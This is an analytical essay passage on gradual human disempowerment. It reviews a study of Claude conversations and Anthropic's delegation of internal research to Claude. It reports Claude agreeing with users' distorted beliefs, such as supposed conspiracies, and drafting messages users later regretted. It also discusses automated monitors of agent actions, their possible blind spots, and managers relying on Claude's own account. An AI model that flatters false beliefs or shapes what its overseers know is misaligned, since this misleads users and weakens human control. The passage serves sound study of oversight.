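In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of lost control in 1.5 million ordinary conversations between members of the public and Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic. The conversations took place during one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic at the time, and the other two also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

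In the paper's terms, a person is situationally disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Forgetting how to navigate by the stars because you have GPS would not count. Since a transcript rarely reveals someone's deeper values, the researchers mainly measured whether a conversation had the potential to cause one of these harms. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, and another rated the potential for harm in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95 percent of its ratings were within one level of a human's. That is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, because a model that rated every moderate case as severe would meet it.

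About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, typically because Claude agreed with something the user already believed, such as a supposed conspiracy against them. Severe potential to distort value judgements or actions was rarer. But moderate or severe potential of some kind appeared in about 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with under 1 percent of those about software development. In some conversations, users repeatedly asked what to say to a romantic partner and seemed to send Claude's words unchanged.

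Signs of actual harm were less common. About one conversation in 2,100 suggested that a user had adopted a distorted belief and acted on it, and about one in 5,600 suggested that a user had acted against their own values. Some users later regretted sending messages that Claude had drafted, with remarks like "it wasn't me". These rates are probably too low, because people who regret following advice don't always come back to say so. Even low rates could produce large totals. If a chatbot had 100 million conversations a day, and one in 1,300 had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, there would be roughly 76,000 such conversations daily.

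In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. This may reflect changes in who gave feedback, how much people trusted AI, or the models themselves. Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with this potential more often than average. If companies train models on such ratings, they may be rewarding Claude and its competitors for taking over decisions that people would later wish they had made themselves.

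The study shows that some people readily hand over personal decisions and like the result, which supports one step in Kulveit's argument. It is much weaker evidence about effective control, because Claude could not overrule these users, who were free to close the window, ask a friend or write their own message. A week of private conversations also can't show whether governments or companies still depend on people. The study suggests a possible connection, though its data don't test it. People working with AI may outcompete people working alone even when the joint work reflects the workers' values less well, and important work could then drift away from what people care about.

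### Delegation inside an AI company

Anthropic has also published figures on how much of its own research it delegates to AI. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese technology news report, Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal work records, messages and documents of July 2026. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how far AI had taken it over, on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. By August, Claude led about 26 percent of the company's AI research and development, up from less than 1 percent in February. Leading means that AI completes most of the task from general instructions while people supervise. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously.

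The rise is so steep that moderate errors in the ratings would not change the overall result, though the evidence would be more convincing if people had rated a sample independently. But the index measures who does the work, and people can delegate most of the work while still deciding what it is for. An architect, for example, may have more control over a building than the staff who draw all the plans. Kulveit and colleagues propose tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI and the amount of money AI spends unsupervised, which would come closer to measuring effective control.

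The rate at which people overrule AI recommendations is hard to interpret on its own. Suppose a benefits office decides 1,000 claims on an AI system's advice, and its staff overrule the system 20 times. If the system made 20 mistakes and the staff caught them all, their review works perfectly. If it made 100 mistakes, and the staff caught 10 and wrongly reversed 10 good decisions, the rate is still 2 percent but the review is nearly useless. An auditor could distinguish these two cases by planting known errors among the claims.

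Anthropic's figures on oversight are similarly ambiguous. IT之家 reports that Anthropic's AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, made more than a billion decisions in August. An automated monitor blocked about 0.002 percent of these, or more than 20,000. A second system reviews completed work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 go to human reviewers. The low blocking rate could mean that the agents rarely do anything dangerous, or that the monitor misses many dangerous actions. The human reviewers see about one flagged transcript in 2,000, so they depend on software to choose the right ones.

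Outsiders have limited means of checking. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to AP (2026). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because it might help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk. Researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of the removed evidence. Anthropic plans to place outside evaluators from several organisations inside the company, with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, according to its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. This would help people keep control in society at large, because a government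 can't revise an arrangement it knows little about.

### Testing Anthropic's control over its own work

Anthropic is a useful case for trying the four client-state tests because it delegates so much to AI. It easily passes the first test, since its directors can remove the chief executive, people choose the directors, and Claude has no vote.

A company's closest equivalent to commanding the armed forces is controlling the computers and what the agents may do on them. Anthropic's staff set these permissions, and the monitor can stop an action before it happens. But no staff could follow a billion decisions a month, so their control depends on how well the monitor works.

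Anthropic could lawfully stop using Claude for research at any time, but it would probably fall behind its competitors. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic favoured giving the world an option to slow or pause the development of the most advanced AI, The Decoder reports. This suggests that slowing down alone would put Anthropic at a disadvantage, though it may also think a pause by one company would achieve little. If Davidson is right that the leaders of a few companies and governments can coordinate, the disadvantage of stopping could be much smaller.

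The last test is what happens when the institution refuses. When the monitor blocks one of Claude's actions, that normally settles the matter. A disagreement about the direction of research would be harder to judge. Suppose managers want to drop the project Claude rates most promising. They can drop it, and Claude makes no threat. But if Claude ran the experiments, wrote the analysis and drew up the list of alternatives, the managers have little besides its account on which to base their decision.

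On this evidence, Anthropic still had effective control of its research in autumn 2026. But the four tests are meant to detect a stronger party that objects, as Moscow did to Imre Nagy, and gradual disempowerment may never involve one. A company could pass all four while its staff slowly lost the ability to judge for themselves. It is therefore as important as any of the four tests to know whether Anthropic's researchers could still do the work, or at least check it, without Claude, and the 26 percent figure doesn't measure that. Anthropic could find out by having a team build a small model without Claude's help and comparing the result with similar work from a few years earlier.
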